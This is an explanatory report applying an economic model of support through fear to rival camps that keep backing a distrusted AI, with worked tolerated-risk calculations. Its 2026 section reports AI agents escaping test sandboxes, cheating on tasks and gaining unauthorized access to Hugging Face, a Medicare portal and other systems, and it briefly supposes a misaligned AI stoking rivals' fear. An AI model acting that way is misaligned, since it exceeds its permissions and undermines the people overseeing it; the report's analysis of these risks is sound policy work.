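# Why rival groups may back an untrustworthy AI out of fear of each other's

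## What it means to back an AI out of fear of a rival

People sometimes keep supporting a leader they distrust because they expect a worse one if they stop. Political economists have studied this with rulers who exploit their supporters, most directly in a model by Gerard Padró i Miquel. Similarly, a country, company or political party may keep running an AI system it partly distrusts, or keep protecting the company that built it, because it expects a rival's system to take the lead otherwise.

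Suppose two countries of similar strength each have an advanced AI system that writes their software, guards their networks and does a growing part of their weapons research. Officials in both countries have caught their own system ignoring limits they had set, and they don't know how much they have missed. Either government could switch its system off tomorrow, but neither does. Officials in one country fear that if they did, their neighbour would soon be ahead in everything that matters. They would rather keep a system they only half trust than be dominated by a neighbour that has one. Officials in the other country reason the same way, and they become more convinced when they see that the first country's system is still running.

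Neither government in this case has to trust its AI or be mistaken about it. Both may even agree that they would be safer with both systems off, and whether they do affects whether promises between them could help. In what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by keeping its system on whatever the other does, so even a believable promise from the rival changes nothing. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather switch off if the other does too, and keeps its system on only because it doubts that the other will. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race between states to build superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks) is a trust dilemma. They accept the premises of those who want to race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are well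 informed and put survival first. But a system that could overpower a great power's army would also be a mortal danger to its owner if the owner lost control of it. The argument depends on those premises. A government that doubts the danger, or thinks itself far more careful than its rival, may prefer to race even if the rival holds back, and it is then in a prisoner's dilemma.

### The basic terms

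A *camp* is any group that decides as one whether to keep backing an AI, such as a country, a company or a political party. A country whose citizens disagree about AI is still one camp if its government decides for all of them. A camp can also be part of a larger one. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are rival camps, but both belong to the American camp in its rivalry with China.

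*Backing* means continuing to run, fund, protect or excuse an AI or its developer when the camp could withdraw. A camp can do this without enthusiasm. A legislature that drops an inquiry into an accident because the developer is a national champion is backing that developer, although it has spent no money and runs no software. A camp that has lost the power to withdraw is no longer backing its AI.

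A *misaligned AI* pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, uses the term more broadly, for goals that conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society at large. The narrower sense is more useful here because it excludes an AI that faithfully helps a government bully its neighbours. Such an AI does what its makers intended, and the neighbours have reason to fear the government rather than the AI.

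*Loss of control* is an outcome in which no human group can correct or stop an AI. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares a number of definitions and finds no common one. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers any loss of the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *International AI Safety Report* includes cases in which people could regain control at extreme cost. The stricter definition above excludes those cases, as well as any in which an AI has escaped its owner's control but another government could still stop it.

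Experts disagree widely about how likely such an outcome is. Some regard human extinction as plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that existing systems were not capable enough for loss of control, but showed early signs of the relevant abilities. According to the report, loss of control would also require that the AI tend to use its abilities harmfully and that people deploy it where it has the access and opportunity to do damage. A camp that keeps backing a distrusted AI helps meet the deployment condition.

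Finally, *fear of replacement* is the expectation that dropping one's own leader or AI will put a rival's in its place. This expectation may be wrong, because the rival may be too far behind to take the lead, or the camp may have a safer system of its own ready to install. In either case, the camp would lose little by withdrawing the AI it distrusts, however much it dislikes the rival.

### Three different fears of a rival's AI

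Fear of replacement does not explain why the replacement would be so bad. People who warn against a rival's AI can mean at least three things, and they do not always notice which one they mean.

Rival groups may fear domination, in which the other side uses a well-controlled AI against them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe the extreme case as a "strategic monopoly", in which one state's AI upends the nuclear balance and leaves its rivals subject to that state's will. The AI does exactly what that state wants, so the better it works, the worse the outcome for the rivals. People can also fear domination by their own side. Katzke and Futerman observe that a system powerful enough to give a state dominance abroad would give whoever controls it unprecedented power at home, so the winning country's citizens might lose their say as well.

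They may also fear that the rival's AI will escape its makers' control. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a state which loses control of its AI in a hurried bid for superiority endangers every other state. The harm hardly depends on whose AI escapes. A camp that cites this danger as its reason for keeping a half-trusted system could therefore reduce the danger by switching that system off, since that would leave only one AI that might escape instead of two. Fear of escape supports keeping the system only if something else is also true, for instance that the camp needs its own AI to contain the rival's, or that a more careful camp in the lead could slow the other one down. Such claims may be true, but they need evidence beyond the danger from the rival's AI.

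The third possibility is a fear of losing out, in which the rival gets richer or wins office. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that countries with more AI chips could outcompete the rest economically. A company worries about market share, and a party about the next election. These losses hurt, but the loser can usually try again. Katzke and Futerman think that if AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, other states could probably keep rough military parity with the leader. The stakes are therefore much lower than under domination or escape, and a camp that accepts a serious risk of loss of control merely to avoid losing out is risking a greater harm to prevent a lesser one. It also has a motive to describe its commercial or electoral worry as a matter of survival.

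The three fears call for different remedies. The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the risks of AI by the kind of measure that reduces them. Against misuse, it proposes restricting access to dangerous capabilities and protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, from theft. Against misalignment, it proposes better oversight during training and, in case that fails, monitoring and access limits that treat the AI as an untrusted insider. Harms that arise from how many actors interact, with no single one at fault, often need new norms or institutions, which a developer can hardly create alone.

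Their scheme does not quite fit fear of domination. By misuse they mean a user acting against the developer's wishes, but a hostile government and its national developer may want the same thing. In that case, none of the developer's safeguards will reassure neighbouring countries. Those countries need a limit on what the rival can or will do with its AI, through a treaty, deterrence or a balance of strength. Fear of escape calls for making the rival's system safer, which can include sharing one's own safety methods. A camp afraid of losing out can try to catch up or negotiate a share of the gains. If that camp is a political party, it needs above all to know that the next election will take place.

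*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly increase the risk that humans will misuse it catastrophically. If that is right, a group that teaches a rival to keep the rival's own AI obedient makes that AI less likely to escape human control, but also gives the rival a more dependable weapon. The paper holds that alignment methods that do not raise the risk of misuse are possible in principle, but it considers good governance essential alongside the technical work.

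### Grounds for distrust in 2026

The officials in the two-country case had seen their own systems ignore limits, and in 2026 real companies and governments had similar experiences with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks of many steps on their own. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before it knew which model was behind it, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot" and reports that the agents also compromised part of the company's own research infrastructure. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs.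 Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that three Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. The two organizations Anthropic had managed to reach by then had noticed nothing. In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance programme, without authorization on 19 June, local time, and retrieved non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made this public on 24 September, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles describes the impact as "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

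These cases differ as evidence of misalignment. OpenAI describes the July behaviour as misaligned and traces it mainly to agents trying to cheat on their test tasks by finding the solutions elsewhere. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure, because the models were wrongly told in their test instructions that they had no internet access, and because it saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Even so, one of its models carried on in four runs after recognizing that the target was real. None of the three cases amounts to loss of control, since the developers could still stop the systems. Neither company describes agents trying to play one camp off against another.

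The incidents also gave people reason to distrust a developer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* summarizes documents released to the Australian parliament, which show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August. It told the responsible agency on 10 September, in an email to a public tip-off inbox. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, conceded to a parliamentary inquiry that the company's response "was not good enough". By then, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

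According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI limited outside scrutiny of the Hugging Face attack by asking the research organizations METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. A later Fortune article (2026) adds that this excluded a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and that outside researchers had revealed another episode, on a German wiki, which OpenAI had apparently decided not to disclose. Anthropic searched for incidents that nobody had reported and notified its evaluation partner and the affected organizations within days, though it began the search only in response to OpenAI's disclosure.

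### Who can withdraw an AI

Switching off a present-day model is mostly a technical job for whoever owns the computers, but deciding to do it is political, because somebody has to weigh a risk that nobody can measure well against a loss that different people will bear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds no established mechanism for checking the risks that developers decide to accept before a release. It also says that some companies judge a new model by how much danger it adds to that posed by existing models. By that test, a competitor's dangerous model can make a company's own model look acceptable.

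A camp may also become unable to decide at all. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) includes among the routes to loss of control a long dependence on AI that leaves people unable to agree to shut it off. He expects automatic circuit-breakers, which cut a system off when it passes a set limit, to cause few political difficulties if governments install them in advance. But measures against an AI that resists need national-security authorization, and the most drastic would shut down power and production and accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. A camp that puts off withdrawal while its dependence grows is likely to face a harder decision later.

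In a state, the government can cancel contracts and end official use, and the legislature can cut funds or pass a ban. Governments can also limit who gets a model. Scientific American reports that the Trump administration had sought to restrict access to such systems on national security grounds before OpenAI's disclosure. A state's power depends on where the developer is. Australian officials could take their own portal offline and complain to OpenAI's chief executive, but the agent belonged to an American company. Australia can stop being a customer and tighten its laws, but only OpenAI or the United States can stop the system itself.

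In a company, the chief executive and the board decide, though they may leave urgent cases to their security staff, and investors and large customers can put pressure on them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model chiefly responsible for the July attack, and Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations, among other pauses. Both companies continued their wider programmes. A company with several models can withdraw one without giving its competitors the lead, so this kind of withdrawal is much easier than leaving the race.

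A political party seldom runs its own advanced AI. It backs a friendly developer by voting in its favor, blocking rules, accepting donations and making excuses for it. The party's leader and legislators can end this backing, and its supporters can force them to by withholding their votes. A party in government also holds the state's powers, but it may hesitate to restrain a developer for fear that the opposition will benefit.

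### The questions that follow

The two-country case shows that the trap is possible but doesn't establish when it holds. Whether a camp is trapped depends on how much worse it expects to fare under its rival, how likely the rival is to take the lead, and how dangerous the camp's own AI can become before withdrawing support is the better choice.

It is also unclear whether an AI could exploit the trap. If a misaligned system's backers stayed with it only because they feared a rival, the system would benefit from that fear and might find ways to increase it. Theorists have modelled the logic of the trap and observers have seen people act on it, but an AI that deliberately exploits it has appeared only in scenarios.

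One camp may be able to stop backing its AI even if the other does not, by sufficiently reducing what it would lose or by making its rival less frightening. If it cannot, the two will have to stop together, and each will want a way to check that the other has really switched its AI off.

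## The economic model of support through fear

*The Control of Politicians in Divided Societies* (Padró i Miquel, 2006) uses an economic model of bad government. It seeks to explain why several African rulers in the decades after independence kept the active support of people they were making poorer. By some estimates, a few of these rulers had personal fortunes as large as their countries' foreign debt. Force alone could hardly have kept them in power, because their regimes were weak and needed many people to defend them. Padró i Miquel argues that supporters feared an equally greedy ruler from another ethnic group, who would treat them worse, and he calls this mechanism the politics of fear. The central quantities in the model are how much worse a group expects to fare under its rival and how likely the rival is to take over. A journal version with the same title appeared in the *Review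 of Economic Studies* in 2007.

### Two groups and a self-serving leader

The model describes a country with two ethnic groups, A and B, whose members cannot change group. At any time, one group holds power through a leader who is one of its members and cares only about diverting public money to himself. Each group has an unlimited supply of identical potential leaders, so supporters who oust a greedy leader can at best replace him with one equally greedy.

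The leader raises money by taxing economic activities. In the poor countries Padró i Miquel had in mind, governments lacked the officials to collect an income tax and got much of their revenue by manipulating crop prices. Each group is better at one activity. If A's farmers grow coffee and B's grow rice, the leader can tax the two crops at different rates, but he must tax all farmers of the same crop equally. A coffee farmer who switches to rice escapes the coffee tax but loses income because she gives up her long-term investment in coffee trees. This specialization loss, written θ, limits how unfair the taxes can be. A leader from group A can tax rice more heavily than coffee by at most B's θ, because B's farmers would switch to coffee if the difference were larger.

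Spending is easier to target. A leader can give patronage, such as government jobs or regional funding, to one group and not the other, because officials can tell who belongs to which group by their language, appearance or home district.

Each period runs in a fixed order:

1. The leader announces a tax on each activity and an amount of patronage for each group.
2. His own group decides whether to support him.
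3. Members of both groups choose their activities.
4. If his group supported him, he carries out his plan, and the group keeps power in the next period with probability γ̄ (gamma-bar). If it did not, he falls at once, the state neither taxes nor spends for that period, and the group keeps power under a new leader with a lower probability, γ.

The difference between γ̄ and γ reflects a lack of settled rules of succession. Ousting a leader starts a contest for power, which his own group may lose. The other group's leader would like to promise A's people fair treatment if they let him take power, but nothing would hold him to that promise afterward.

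### The support condition

While A's leader is in power, a member of group A earns income ω before tax, pays a tax τ on her activity, and values the patronage her group receives at R. V(own leader) is the total she can expect from a period that begins with her own group in power and from all later periods. V(rival leader) is the same total if the period begins with the other group in power. She gives the next period a weight of δ relative to the present one, where δ is between 0 and 1.

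If her group keeps its leader, she can expect

ω − τ + R + δ[γ̄ V(own leader) + (1 − γ̄) V(rival leader)].

If her group ousts him, she pays no tax and receives no patronage this period, and can expect

ω + δ[γ V(own leader) + (1 − γ) V(rival leader)].

She will support the leader as long as the first amount is at least as large as the second. Her income appears in both and cancels out. Rearranging the rest gives the *support condition*:

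τ − R ≤ δ(γ̄ − γ)[V(own leader) − V(rival leader)]

The left side is the leader's net extraction, which is the tax he takes from each supporter minus the value of what he gives back. The right side is what a supporter would lose in the future by helping to oust him. This loss depends on how much she cares about the future (δ), the replacement cost and the fear gap. The *replacement cost*, γ̄ − γ, is how much her group's chance of keeping power falls when it drops its leader. The *fear gap*, V(own leader) − V(rival leader), is how much worse she expects to fare if the rival group is in power.

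A leader needs both factors because they multiply. He could extract nothing on balance if his group could replace him without weakening its hold on power, however frightening the rival was, or if the rival's leader would treat the group no worse than he does. He therefore gains when his supporters have more to fear, and in one extension of the model he deliberately creates hostility between the groups. Where institutions are strong, changing leaders weakens a group's hold on power less, although Padró i Miquel thinks voters in established democracies face a milder form of the same dilemma.

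People support a leader who leaves them worse off than they would be during a period with no working government, because such a period might end with the rival in charge. In *Oligarchies, Dictatorships and Political Transitions*, lecture slides restating the model, Ponzetto (2010) notes that net extraction equals the group's loss compared with anarchy.

### How far the leader goes

A self-serving leader takes as much as the support condition allows, since he gains nothing by taking less and his supporters would oust him if he took more. At that point they are indifferent between keeping him and ousting him, and in equilibrium they keep him. Power changes hands only when the rival group seizes it, which happens with probability 1 − γ̄. Padró i Miquel proves that this is the only equilibrium in which people base their decisions on who holds power and what has happened so far in the current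 period.

Outsiders pay the same tax as supporters plus their own specialization loss, and they receive no patronage. The leader gives patronage to his own group because it lets him tax everyone more. If he gives each supporter patronage that she values at one unit, he can raise her tax by one unit and leave her no worse off. He can then also raise the outsiders' tax by one unit, since switching activities has become no more attractive to them. Everyone pays the higher taxes, but only supporters receive the patronage, so he keeps spending on it after it has stopped being worth its cost. If his group makes up half the population, he stops only when another unit of spending is worth half a unit to its recipients, and if his group is smaller, he wastes even more.

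The leader also has reason to prefer benefits that depend on his staying in power. In an extension of the model, leaders overspend on public jobs for their supporters and invest too little in roads, schools and hospitals, which everybody could still use after a coup.

### A worked example

Suppose δ and γ̄ are both 0.9, γ is 0.5, θ is 1 for both groups and, for simplicity, there is no patronage. Since outsiders pay 1 more per period than supporters, people in group A pay 1 more under B's leader than under their own.

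This disadvantage tends to last. A group in power has a 0.9 chance of keeping power in the next period, while a group out of power has a 0.1 chance of gaining it. The expected disadvantage in the next period is therefore 0.8, which the discount factor of 0.9 reduces to 0.72. It shrinks by the same proportion in each later period, so the fear gap is 1 + 0.72 + 0.72² + ..., or about 3.57. The replacement cost is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The leader can take 0.9 × 0.4 × 3.57, or about 1.29, from each supporter and about 2.29 from each outsider.

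Suppose that both groups become better at holding on to power when they change leaders, so that γ rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the replacement cost falls from 0.4 to 0.1. The fear gap remains 3.57, because outsiders still pay 1 more than supporters. But supporters can now punish their own leader at less risk, so the leader can take only about 0.32 from each supporter and 1.32 from each outsider.

### Amplification

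The tax a leader can impose on his own group depends on the tax the rival leader would impose on it. With the original numbers, the support condition lets him take 0.5625 times as much as the rival would. In the first example, this again gives 0.5625 × 2.29 = 1.29.

Suppose that γ is 0.5 again and that only group B's θ doubles, from 1 to 2, perhaps because B's farmers have planted tree crops of their own. A's farmers can change crops as easily as before, but they suffer too:

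- A leader from group A can now charge B's people 2 more than his own supporters. B's people therefore have more to fear from him, and B's leader could take about 1.85 from each of them when in power, up from 1.29.
- B's leader would charge A's people 1 more than that, or 2.85, up from 2.29. They now have more to fear as well, so their own leader can take about 1.60 from each of them.
- This makes A's leader a still greater threat to B's people, and so on. The increases get smaller each time, and A's leader ends up taking about 1.75 from each of his own supporters.

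Padró i Miquel calls this the amplification of kleptocracy, or rule by thieves. More generally, *amplification* means that one group's fear lets the leaders of both groups behave worse. A's people pay more even while B's leader is out of power, because they expect him to treat them worse if he takes power.

The process also works in reverse. If only group A raises its γ to 0.8, its leader can take about 0.44 from each supporter. B's people then have less to fear from A's leader, so their own leader can take only about 0.81 from each of them. The table below gives the tax per person in each case, depending on who rules.

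| Case | A's leader: from A | A's leader: from B | B's leader: from B | B's leader: from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 1.29 | 2.29 | 1.29 | 2.29 |
| γ = 0.8 for both groups | 0.32 | 1.32 | 0.32 | 1.32 |
| θ = 2 for group B only | 1.75 | 3.75 | 2.11 | 3.11 |
| γ = 0.8 for group A only | 0.44 | 1.44 | 0.81 | 1.81 |

### Why threats from the leader's own group fail

Supporters might try to get better treatment by threatening their leader. Suppose group A vows to oust any leader who takes more than 0.5 from each member. If a leader takes 1, the group must tolerate it or risk losing power, and with the original numbers it prefers to tolerate anything up to 1.29. Expecting later leaders to respect the vow doesn't make it more credible, because members would then expect to live well under their own side. They would have more to lose from a change of power, so they would tolerate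 about 1.73 today.

Padró i Miquel argues that ousting a leader is the worst thing his supporters can do to him, since he gets nothing once he is out. The threat of being ousted already keeps him within the support condition, and his supporters would hurt themselves by ousting him over a smaller offence.

The argument assumes that tolerating one greedy leader does not change how later leaders behave. If supporters believed that tolerating him even once would encourage every future leader to take more, they would have another reason to oust him, which might be enough to make them do it. Padró i Miquel analyzes this kind of reputation for ousting greedy leaders only where two groups each promise to oust their own leader if he steals from anybody, which requires the groups to trust each other.

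### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out two things that help real rulers stay in power. In the model, members of a group always act together, whereas real supporters may each wait for someone else to move first. The leader also cannot repress his supporters, so if they remove him, they lose only a period of government and risk losing power. Padró i Miquel made these choices to isolate the effect of fear, and a ruler who could also divide or terrorize his supporters could presumably take even more from them.

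*Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier, 2004) explains that such rulers survive by stopping groups from cooperating, because people need one another's help to depose them. In Padró i Miquel's model, the leader's supporters could remove him whenever they liked without that help, but they are too afraid of who would come next.

Fear can also make people give up safeguards against their own leader. *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik, 2013) models a country in which a poor majority elects the president but a rich elite may be able to bribe him. Checks and balances limit how much he can take for himself, which also makes him cheaper to bribe. If the voters think bribery is likely enough, they prefer to remove the checks and let him enrich himself. The supporters in Padró i Miquel's model instead fear that another group will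 replace their leader.

Some of Padró i Miquel's other simplifications may exaggerate how trapped supporters are. In his model, all would-be leaders are identical, so a group that ousts its leader gets a single period without taxes and no lasting improvement. A group with a more honest candidate ready would gain more from a change and would tolerate less. The model also omits cases in which a leader needs the support of some outsiders as well as his own group. According to Stanford's business school, where he used to teach, Padró i Miquel points out that mathematical models in the social sciences test whether ideas are logically consistent and do not necessarily prove a conclusion true.

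### Kenya after 1978

Padró i Miquel cites Kenya as a country where a change of leader also moved power from one ethnic group to another. The first president, Jomo Kenyatta, was a Kikuyu, and the Kikuyu had dominated politics since independence in 1963. When he died in August 1978, his vice-president, Daniel arap Moi, a Kalenjin, took over.

*The Value of Democracy* (Burgess, Jedwab and colleagues, 2015), which Padró i Miquel co-wrote, describes how Moi quickly replaced the heads of the army, the police and state enterprises with Kalenjin loyalists after Kikuyu officers led an attempted coup in 1982. It also reports that the paved road network spread visibly into Kalenjin districts between 1979 and 1992 but hardly grew in Kikuyu ones. From 1963 to 2011, districts that shared the president's ethnicity received about twice the road spending expected for their population.

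Kenya's experience fits the idea of a fear gap, since the Kikuyu lost jobs and roads after power passed to another group. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the model. Kenyatta died of natural causes, so his supporters never had to choose whether to oust him, and it is unclear whether they had backed him out of fear. Moi also came to power as the constitution prescribed, without the chaotic succession that Padró i Miquel describes.

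The road data also qualify his 2006 claim that African democracies had tolerated corrupt rulers just as dictatorships had. Burgess and colleagues found that the favouritism in road building disappeared in Kenya's democratic periods, even under the same president. They attribute this to tighter limits on presidents, including a freer press and a more active parliament. In the model, limits on favouritism would narrow the fear gap and so reduce what a leader could take from his own supporters.

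### A test in Indian villages

Anderson and Francois tested the role of the replacement cost more directly in *Political Quotas and Governance* (2020), later published as *Reservations and the politics of fear* (2023). They studied villages in the Indian state of Maharashtra, where politics runs along caste lines and the electoral commission reserves the post of village head for disadvantaged castes in randomly chosen villages. If a rival group cannot win the post, a group can drop a poor leader without losing power, so the replacement cost falls to zero and leaders should have to govern better.

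Anderson and Francois adapted the model to villages where leaders can hardly tax anyone. In their version, leaders exploit their supporters by shirking, mainly by making too little effort to obtain the funds and anti-poverty programmes the village is entitled to. Challengers from the leader's own group can promise to work harder, but supporters may still keep him because they fear a new candidate would lose to the other group.

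Reservations should help most when a group is mid-sized and its hold on the post is uncertain. They should make little difference to a very small group, which would otherwise have almost no chance of holding the post, or to a very large one, which never fears losing it. In the village data, governance improved markedly on every measure when the post was reserved for a mid-sized group, but not when it was reserved for a small or large one. Reserving posts for women brought no such improvement, which the theory also predicts because the villagers do not form political groups by gender.

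Random selection makes it unlikely that the reserved villages were already better run, and Anderson and Francois could not find another theory that readily explains why only mid-sized groups benefited. The match with the model is imperfect because each reservation covers a broad category of castes, while village politics is organized around narrower sub-castes. Anderson and Francois also inferred the role of fear from how well leaders governed in different villages, which is less direct than observing why people supported those leaders.

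## Applying the model to an AI that may escape control

When Padró i Miquel's model is applied to AI, an AI system or the company that develops it takes the place of the greedy ruler, and the camp that backs it takes the place of his ethnic group. The taxes he takes from his supporters correspond to the risk of losing control that the camp accepts and the autonomy it gives up by letting the AI make more of the camp's decisions.

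*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how conceded autonomy can add up without a sudden takeover. As AI replaces human labour and thinking in the economy, culture and government, voting and consumer choice give people less influence over these systems. In this respect, conceding autonomy is worse than paying a tax. A farmer who pays a heavy tax this year can still turn against the ruler next year, but a camp that has handed over its decisions may be unable to take them back.

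Ousting the ruler corresponds to switching to a safer but weaker AI. A camp that switches can gain something lasting because the new AI is less likely to escape, whereas supporters who oust a greedy ruler can only get another greedy one. The switch also makes the camp less likely to stay ahead of its rival.

The comparison between a ruler and a developer is weaker when it comes to motives. A ruler keeps what he extracts, so he takes as much as his supporters will bear. A developer gains from the shortcuts that cause danger, such as skipping tests to release a model sooner, but not from the danger itself. It would also suffer along with everyone else if the model escaped, so it may take less risk than its camp would accept. A misaligned AI would have a motive more like the ruler's. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, explains that power, autonomy and resources would help an AI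 pursue almost any goal, so it would tend to seek more of them.

### How much risk a camp will tolerate

The following one-shot version of the model is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. Two camps compete for a decisive lead in AI, and one of them will win it. One camp has to choose between keeping its current AI and replacing it with a safer one.

- The camp wins with probability w_K if it keeps its AI and w_D if it drops it.
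- If the camp wins, its present AI escapes control with probability p, and the safer one with probability p0.
- A safe win is worth 1 to the camp and loss of control is worth 0.
- A rival's win is worth R = (1 − q)r, where q is the chance that the rival's AI escapes and r is the value of living under a rival that keeps control.

If the camp keeps its AI, it can expect

w_K(1 − p) + (1 − w_K)R.

If it switches to the safer one, it can expect

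w_D(1 − p0) + (1 − w_D)R.

It prefers to keep its AI if the first amount is larger. Subtracting R from both leaves the condition w_K(1 − p − R) > w_D(1 − p0 − R). Solving for p shows that the camp keeps its AI as long as p is below

p* = 1 − R − (w_D/w_K)(1 − p0 − R).

This is the camp's *tolerated risk*, the highest probability of loss of control at which it still prefers to keep its own AI. The same formula can be written as

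p* = p0 + [(w_K − w_D)/w_K] × (1 − p0 − R),

which resembles the original support condition. The camp accepts the risk of the safer AI plus an extra amount, and that amount is the product of a replacement cost and a fear gap. The replacement cost is the share of its chance of winning that the camp gives up by switching. The fear gap is how much better it would fare by winning with the safer AI than by losing to the rival. If the safer AI were just as likely to win, the camp would tolerate no extra risk at all, however much it feared the rival.

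Suppose w_K is 0.8, w_D is 0.4, p0 is 0.02, q is 0.2 and r is 0.25. A rival's win is then worth 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, and the tolerated risk is 1 − 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.78, or 41%. The table shows how the tolerated risk changes with the camp's circumstances.

| Case | r | w_D | q | R | Tolerated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 41% |
| Less frightening rival | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 21% |
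| Stronger safe AI | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 12% |
| Both changes | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 7% |
| Rival's AI more likely to escape | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 46% |

A camp can accept a 41% risk without being reckless or misinformed, because it considers the alternative slightly worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials might reason this way. During the Cold War, the slogan "Better dead than Red" implied that losing to the enemy was worse than risking nuclear war. In an AI race, similar thinking could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

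The last row of the table shows how general warnings about AI can make a camp more attached to its own system. If new research persuades the camp that the rival's AI is much more likely to escape, raising q from 0.2 to 0.6, the camp tolerates a 46% chance of its own AI escaping instead of 41%. This happens only if the camp thinks the warnings apply mainly to the rival's AI. If the same research also raises its estimate of its own AI's p by more than five percentage points, switching becomes more attractive on balance.

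The effect is larger for a camp that could live with the rival's rule. If r is 0.75, the same rise in q lifts the tolerated risk from 21% to 36%, because the camp has more to lose if the rival's AI escapes. The effect also depends on the assumption that only the winner's AI can escape, so winning removes the danger from the rival's AI. If that AI could escape whoever won, q would reduce the value of both choices in the same proportion, and with the original values of the other quantities, the tolerated risk would be 38.5% for any q.

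Amplification still occurs in this version, but it is weak. Suppose the rival faces the same numbers and runs its own AI at the highest risk it will tolerate. The first camp then has more to fear from the rival winning, so it tolerates more risk itself, which in turn gives the rival more to fear. The highest risk each camp will tolerate settles at 44%, only slightly above the first camp's initial 41%. The increase is small because the first camp already expected so little from life under the rival that a greater chance of losing it hardly matters.

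### Disagreement about the rival

Two officials can agree on every technical fact about their own AI and still disagree about whether to keep it. With the original win probabilities, an official who sets r at 0.25 and q at 0.6 would keep an AI with a 30% chance of escaping, while a colleague who sets r at 0.75 and q at 0.2 would drop it.

*How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers both quantities for a future led by the Chinese Communist Party. It tentatively predicts that people's average welfare would be fairly high, partly because a government that nobody could overthrow might have less need to police what people say. But it argues that such a future would miss most of the value that a freer society could gain through moral progress. Whether this makes r high or low depends on what a safe win for one's own side, which counts as 1,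 would be like. If it means roughly the life people have now, r may be close to 1, but if it means a utopia, r may be close to 0 even though life under the rival would be comfortable.

The same author expects a Chinese lead to mean less effort to prevent an AI takeover, which implies a high q. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, a post from June 2026, suggests the opposite, because a party preoccupied with staying in power should see an uncontrollable AI as a threat to its rule and may act sooner than an American government reluctant to interfere with private companies. However, the post adds that officials in authoritarian states tend to ignore problems or fix them superficially to avoid being labelled troublemakers. Both posts infer how a government would behave from its general character, so neither gives a camp much basis for estimating q precisely.

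The value of r also depends on who is judging. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, written by a citizen of neither China nor the United States, asks why so many people assume that an American artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broadly human abilities, would be better than a Chinese one. The fear gap may be small for someone who would be a foreigner under either. A government that joins one side's race on behalf of such people would be accepting a risk for a difference they might hardly notice.

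### Where an AI differs from a greedy ruler

A ruler's greed enriches him at other people's expense, but loss of control harms both camps. This gives rivals a shared interest that the ethnic groups in the original model lack, so the trap should be easier to get out of if they can act together. The shared interest does little to help a camp that decides alone. With the original numbers and a p of 41%, the camp is indifferent between keeping its AI and switching. If it keeps its AI, the chance that either side's AI escapes is 0.8 × 0.41 + 0.2 × 0.2, or about 37%. If it switches, the chance is about 13%. Someone who cared only about avoiding loss of control would want the camp to switch once p exceeded 11%.

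The formula also leaves out the link between an AI's danger and the value of winning. An AI strong enough to defeat a rival's army could also defeat its owner's. Katzke and Futerman think such strength would make loss of control both more likely and more harmful. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, makes a similar point about people who call it crucial to beat a rival but dismiss worries about alignment. If AI resembles electricity or cars, a country that falls behind can copy the technology and catch up. Falling behind would be fatal only if AI were so powerful that its owner should worry about controlling it.

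This link weakens the trap. A camp cannot consistently use both a very low r and a low p to justify keeping its AI if it gets the first by imagining an all-powerful AI in the rival's hands and the second by imagining its own AI as an ordinary tool. If AI is that powerful, p may exceed even a high tolerated risk. If it is an ordinary technology, p is low, but the camp also has much less reason to fear the rival's lead.

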